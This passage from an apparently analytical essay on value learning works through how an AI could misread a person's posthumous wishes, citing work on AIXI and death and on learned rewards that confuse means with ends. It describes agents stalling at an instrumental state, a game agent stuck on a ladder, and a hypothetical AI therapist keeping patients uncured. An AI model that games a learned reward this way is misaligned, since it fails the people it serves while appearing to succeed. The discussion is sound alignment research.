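The equation also doesn't specify a time period. *w(Ben)* could cover the rest of Ben's life or only the years in which Ana is alive, so the equation fits both a survival-conditional desire and an unconditional one. A machine needs to distinguish the two. Russell remarks that a robot that watches him drink coffee should learn that he wants coffee, not come to want coffee itself. When he dies, the robot can stop making it. But his death is not a reason for the robot to stop looking after his friends, unless his concern for them was also conditional on his being alive.

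A further choice arises when a machine serves several people. In Russell's example, a robot maximises the sum of two people's utilities. Suppose that *C* is 0.5 and, for simplicity, that Ben doesn't care about Ana. The sum is then:

U(Ana) + U(Ben) = w(Ana) + 1.5 × w(Ben)

Ben's wellbeing counts once for his own sake and half as much again for Ana's. Suppose the robot has a free hour in which it could improve Ben's life by 4 units or the life of a friendless stranger by 5. While Ana is alive, it helps Ben, because 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is more than 5. If it drops Ana from the sum when she dies, it helps the stranger, because Ben's gain then counts as only 4. Dropping her is a moral decision, and some people will think it is right because the interests of the dead should not compete with those of the living. But a programmer could make that decision by accident, by having the software add up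 the utilities of current users.

Even the size of *C* is hard to learn from behaviour. Russell notes that it may be hard to tell someone who cares a lot but is also envious from someone who cares a little and feels no envy. His model of envy subtracts an amount that grows with the gap between the other person's wellbeing and one's own. If Ana has a caring factor of 0.8 and an envy factor of 0.2, her utility is:

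w(Ana) + 0.8 × w(Ben) − 0.2 × (w(Ben) − w(Ana)) = 1.2 × w(Ana) + 0.6 × w(Ben)

This is 1.2 times the utility of an Ana who has a caring factor of 0.5 and no envy, so the two would make the same choices in every situation. The difference matters only if a machine disregards envy, which Russell considers but finds risky. The machine would then give Ben's wellbeing a weight of 0.8 for the envious Ana and 0.5 for the other.

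### Death as the end of reward

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) asked what death means for a machine that maximises reward. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment but could not run on a real computer. At each step AIXI acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. They define death as the point at which the percepts stop, and prove that, for an agent maximising its total expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0.

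When a model gives death a value of 0, the agent's attitude to death depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. An agent that can die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.6 at each will choose to live, because living is worth 6. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −4 while death is still worth 0, so the agent will choose to die. In a model without death, the same subtraction would not change the agent's choices. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative.

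A similar problem affects a machine that is learning what Ana wants. Suppose it has observed only choices that made no difference to how long she would live. It can learn from them how much better one year is for her than another, but not the overall level of her rewards. Then a doctor offers her a treatment that would give her two more years but use up a legacy for Ben that is worth 5 to her. She should accept if an ordinary year is worth 3 to her, since two years would be worth 6, but refuse if it is worth 2. Her earlier choices fit both figures, so the machine cannot weigh her remaining life against what she wants to happen after it.

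Martin and colleagues point out that a designer can also set the reward for death explicitly. But in their model this reward is a single number, the same however the agent dies, so the model cannot distinguish between Ana dying after providing for Ben and Ana dying without having provided for him. It would need several death states with different rewards to do that.

AIXI can learn only from histories in which it is still alive, so each time it survives a danger, it becomes more confident that there was no danger. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course eventually falls to zero. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. But once it is sure that its present course will never end in death, it has no reason to plan for what follows its death, whatever payoff its designer has attached to dying.

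### Folding the future into a payoff at death

If the payoff at death can vary with what a person has done, it can represent a great deal. Suppose Ana has a utility function *U* over whole histories, including everything that happens after she dies. Let *h_T* be the history up to her death, and define:

F(h_T) = E[ U(h) | h_T ]

*F* is the average of *U* over all the ways the world might continue, weighted by how likely Ana would think each of them, given everything that had happened up to her death. For any plan *a* that she could follow in life:

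E[ U(h) | a ] = E[ F(h_T) | a ]

The equation holds because Ana does nothing after she dies. Her plan can affect later events only through what she leaves behind, such as a signed deed or a child she raised, and *h_T* includes all of that. Averaging over the continuations first and then over her possible lives gives the same result as averaging over everything at once.

A model that stops at Ana's death and gives her *F* as a reward at that moment therefore ranks all her plans exactly as *U* does, so it predicts every choice she will ever make. Observing her behaviour under a single set of beliefs could not show whether she values the future itself or only a reward at the moment of death.

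The size of *F* depends entirely on *U* and Ana's beliefs, so including *F* in a model doesn't mean that she secretly wants the payoff. The penicillin in the earlier example likewise had no utility of its own. The two models predict Ana equally well, but they aren't equally useful for helping her. If a machine knows things that she doesn't, *F* will contain her mistakes. The machine may also still be running after she has died, when *F* has already been delivered.

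### Ana's trust

Suppose Ana can pay 3 to sign a deed setting up a trust for Ben that will begin after her death. She thinks the trust has an 80% chance of producing an outcome worth 10 to her. In an "outcome model", the reward comes from the outcome, so signing has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. In a "signing model", she gets a reward of 8 for signing. Both models predict that she will sign, for a net gain of 5.

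Ana then learns that the company running the trust is in trouble. The table shows what signing is worth in each model, after subtracting the cost of 3, as she lowers her estimate of the trust's chance of working.

| Chance of working | Outcome model | Signing model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 30% | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | −2 | 5 |

The models make the same prediction as long as the chance is above 30%. At 10%, only the signing model predicts that Ana will sign. The full payoff *F* would have fallen when Ana learned the news, because what she has learned is part of the history up to her death. The signing model is wrong because it treats a figure that depended on her beliefs as a fixed reward for an act.

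The signing model could keep its reward of 8 and still get every case right if it corrected the reward later. It would credit 8 when Ana signs. Once the result was in, it would take back the 8 and credit what the outcome was really worth, which is 10 if the trust works and 0 if it fails. At an 80% chance of success, the correction averages zero:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−8) = 0

At 10% it averages −7, which leaves 1, the correct value:

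0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−8) = −7

But the result comes in after Ana has died, so a model that adds up rewards only over her life stops before the correction happens.

The difference is greatest if the machine can act after Ana's death. Suppose it finds a mistake in the deed that has cut the trust's chance of working to 10%, and a lawyer can restore the chance to 80% for a fee of 1 from Ana's estate. Under the outcome model, the repair is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the machine pays the lawyer. Under the signing model, the repair is worth nothing, because Ana got everything she wanted when she signed, so the machine doesn't pay.

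### Observations that would separate the models

Changing the price of the trust doesn't help distinguish the two models. At an 80% chance of success, both predict that Ana will sign at any price below 8.

Changing her beliefs does help. Suppose the machine initially gives the two models equal probability, and people do what the correct model predicts 90% of the time. If Ana refuses to sign when she thinks the chance is 10%, the probability of the outcome model rises from 50% to 90%. A second refusal in similar circumstances raises it to about 99%. The machine doesn't have to deceive her to learn this, because people's beliefs change anyway as they read the news or take advice.

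To infer from a woman's choices how much she cares about what happens to Ben after her death, a value-learning model also needs information about her beliefs. If she values a good outcome for him at 10 and thinks a trust has an 80% chance of securing it, she will pay up to 8 for the trust. A woman who values the outcome at 16 but gives the trust a 50% chance will also pay up to 8. If bad news halves both probabilities, each woman will pay up to 4. They make the same choices in both cases, although the second cares much more about Ben.

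Asking Ana to compare finished histories removes the uncertainty. In one history she pays for the trust and it fails after her death, and in the other she never sets it up. The outcome model gives the failed trust a value of −3, and the signing model gives it 5. If she prefers the history without the trust, the outcome model is correct.

Asking Ana to compare finished histories also separates the outcome model from a model in which she wants only the comfort of believing that Ben will be safe. If comfort is all she wants, a history in which she dies confident and the trust later fails is still worth 8 − 3 = 5 to her. The dying father's choice has the same structure. Varying Ana's beliefs cannot separate the two models if her comfort grows with the chance of success, because she will then sign in the same cases under either one. The weakness of comparing histories is that it relies on what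 Ana says she prefers, and people may not know what they prefer or may want to sound generous.

If Ana keeps giving when Ben can't find out, she isn't doing it for his thanks. But she still gets the pleasure of signing, so secret gifts don't distinguish the signing model from the outcome model.

The machine can also ask for her reasons. An answer such as "So that Ben has somewhere to live" favours the outcome model, though she may be wrong about her own motives. Asking what would change her mind would be more useful, because her answer could show whether she would still sign a worthless deed.

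### When a learned reward turns means into ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a standard learning method can produce the same error as the signing model, and that the error can have severe consequences. It starts with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that understood her reason would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

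Marklund and colleagues distinguish the *reward* of a state, which expresses what someone wants as an end, from its *value*, which also counts what is likely to follow. More exactly, the value *V* of a state is the expected sum, from that state onwards, of the amounts by which each reward exceeds the long-run average, if the person acts as well as possible. A learned reward function *r̂* "conflates" the true reward *r* with *V* if:

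c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The constants *c* > 0 and *k* only change the scale and starting point of *r̂*. The important number is β, the degree of conflation (0 < β ≤ 1). When β is small, the learned reward is almost correct, and when β is 1, it is the value.

The main example has three states. The "common state" has a reward of 0, the "instrumental goal" has a reward of −1, and the "terminal goal" has a large reward *M*. At each step, a machine can try to move or stay where it is. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and leads to the instrumental goal. From there the machine can move straight to the terminal goal, which always leads back to the common state.

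Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1%. A machine that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It collects 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 to the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under this learned reward, going round the cycle earns 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The machine therefore stays there permanently, one step short of what the person wanted, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

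This takes very little conflation. In the example, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because the terminal goal is only a step away. A degree of conflation just over 2% therefore raises the instrumental goal's learned reward enough to make staying at that goal the best policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the three-state example, however small the degree of conflation, the machine will end up with an average of −1 if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

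### How the conflation arises

Two further theorems explain how ordinary learning produces conflation. In a widely used method, people say which of two short sequences of events they prefer. The software treats the preferred sequence as the one with more reward *in* it. But people also consider where a sequence leads. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the final state to the rewards along the way.

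Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state. Anything the person feels about the starting state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states the steps lead to. The software wrongly treats the difference in value as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation, with β equal to 1.

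Their last theorem applies this to the three-state example, where the machine again ends up with an average of −1. This time *M* need not be large, and with an ε of 1%, anything above about 1.01 is enough. Longer sequences give a mixture of reward and value instead of the value alone, but Marklund and colleagues expect the result to be just as bad.

They also describe a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which a machine with a learned reward function played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to get past a ladder to reach a key, but the machine stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because its reward function rewarded it for being there. They also give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer. A machine that has learned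 to treat each short success as an end might keep producing them and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would leave.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and it assumes a person who judges the value of every state perfectly, which real people do not. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever a highly rewarding state is hard to revisit and a state that merely leads to it is easy to revisit, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

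The example doesn't involve a death either, and the machine can repeat the cycle forever. Still, Ana's trust has both troublesome features. The outcome she wants comes once, after her death, but she can sign a deed every week. If signing is worth 8 and costs 3, a machine that has learned the signing model should encourage her to sign a new deed every Sunday, for a gain of 5 each time. Under the outcome model, further deeds waste money unless they make Ben safer.

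### Recovering the ends

Identifiability is the question of what a learner could find out from unlimited data of a given kind. Russell reports formal guarantees that inverse reinforcement learning can discover enough about someone's preferences to act as successfully as that person does. These guarantees concern behaviour, but as the folding argument shows, a model can match everything Ana does in life and still be wrong about what she wants to happen after her death.

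Marklund and colleagues also mention Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 method for adding rewards to a model without changing how it ranks policies. The corrected signing model does this by giving a reward early and taking it back later. The method can speed up learning, but it also means that a person's choices between policies can't reveal whether the true reward function includes the added rewards.

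The mathematics of the three-state example suggests a way to recover the true rewards. If a learner knows that people's choices reflect value, and also knows what they expect to happen next, it can subtract the value of what they expect from the value of where they are. The values of the three states, counting the common state as 0, are about 0, 97.06 and 99.03. The subtractions are:

- **Common state:** 0 − (0.01 × 97.06 + 0.99 × 0) = −0.97
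- **Instrumental goal:** 97.06 − 99.03 = −1.97
- **Terminal goal:** 99.03 − 0 = 99.03

Each answer is 0.97 below the true reward because rewards are measured relative to the long-run average. The differences between the rewards are correct, and the instrumental goal is again the worst of the three states.

Ana's death leaves this calculation incomplete, because the learner never observes her making a choice in a later state. It can infer that having signed the deed is worth 8 to her, but it has no later value to subtract. Her judgements about finished histories can supply that value. If she values a trust that works at 10 and one that fails at 0, and thinks the trust has an 80% chance of working, then the reward for signing itself is 8 − (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 0, and the whole 8 comes from what she hopes will happen to Ben.

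In practice, a learner will know people's beliefs only roughly, and Marklund and colleagues warn that separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult. They report a partly encouraging result from Knox and colleagues (2024), who considered learned rewards that measure how much worse an action is than the best available one. Mistaking this measure for a reward does no harm if the measure is exact, because the best policy stays the same. But machines that maximised an approximate version did badly in a set of test environments.

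*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes another approach. It describes a robot that has no knowledge or beliefs about what people actually want, and instead tries to increase their combined long-term power. Such a robot can't mistake Ana's means for her ends. It would presumably help her set up the trust if that increased her power. But a dead person has no power to increase, so after her death it would protect the trust only if doing so gave power to the living. It would also try to increase the power of people in later centuries, as far as its discounting of the future allowed, whether or not anyone alive today cared about them.

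### Mistaking a friend for a source of company

A machine can also make the opposite mistake and record an end as a means. Suppose Ana phones Ben every Sunday, drives him to hospital and lends him money when he is short. A machine might infer that she does this only because she wants company, since a friend who is ill or penniless visits less often. It would then set *C* to zero in Russell's equation and count Ben's wellbeing only through its effect on Ana's.

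While the friendship goes well, this model may predict Ana's behaviour about as accurately as one that includes concern for Ben. It fails in cases like the one in the substitution test. If a conversation program amused Ana more than Ben did, the machine would infer that she no longer needed him, and might stop reminding her of Ben's hospital appointments.

During her life, Ana can notice such mistakes and object. Russell's proposal relies on this, because a machine that is uncertain about her preferences has a reason to let her correct it or switch it off. After her death, she can no longer do either. Her need for company has ended, so the machine's model includes no remaining wish of hers about Ben. If a trustee then emptied the fund, the model would give the machine no reason to intervene on her behalf. It would treat her concern for Ben as survival-conditional, although she had never limited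 it to her lifetime.

A machine that remained uncertain would do better. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to Ana having cared what happened to Ben, as the outcome model holds, and 50% to her having wanted only his company. Repairing the deed costs 1 and is worth 7 if she cared and nothing if she didn't, so its expected value is 3.5 and the machine should make the repair. If the probability that she cared were only 10%, the expected value would be 0.7, less than the cost, and the machine should leave the deed alone. The decision depends on a probability that the machine could have settled while Ana was alive by asking what she wanted it to do for Ben after her death.
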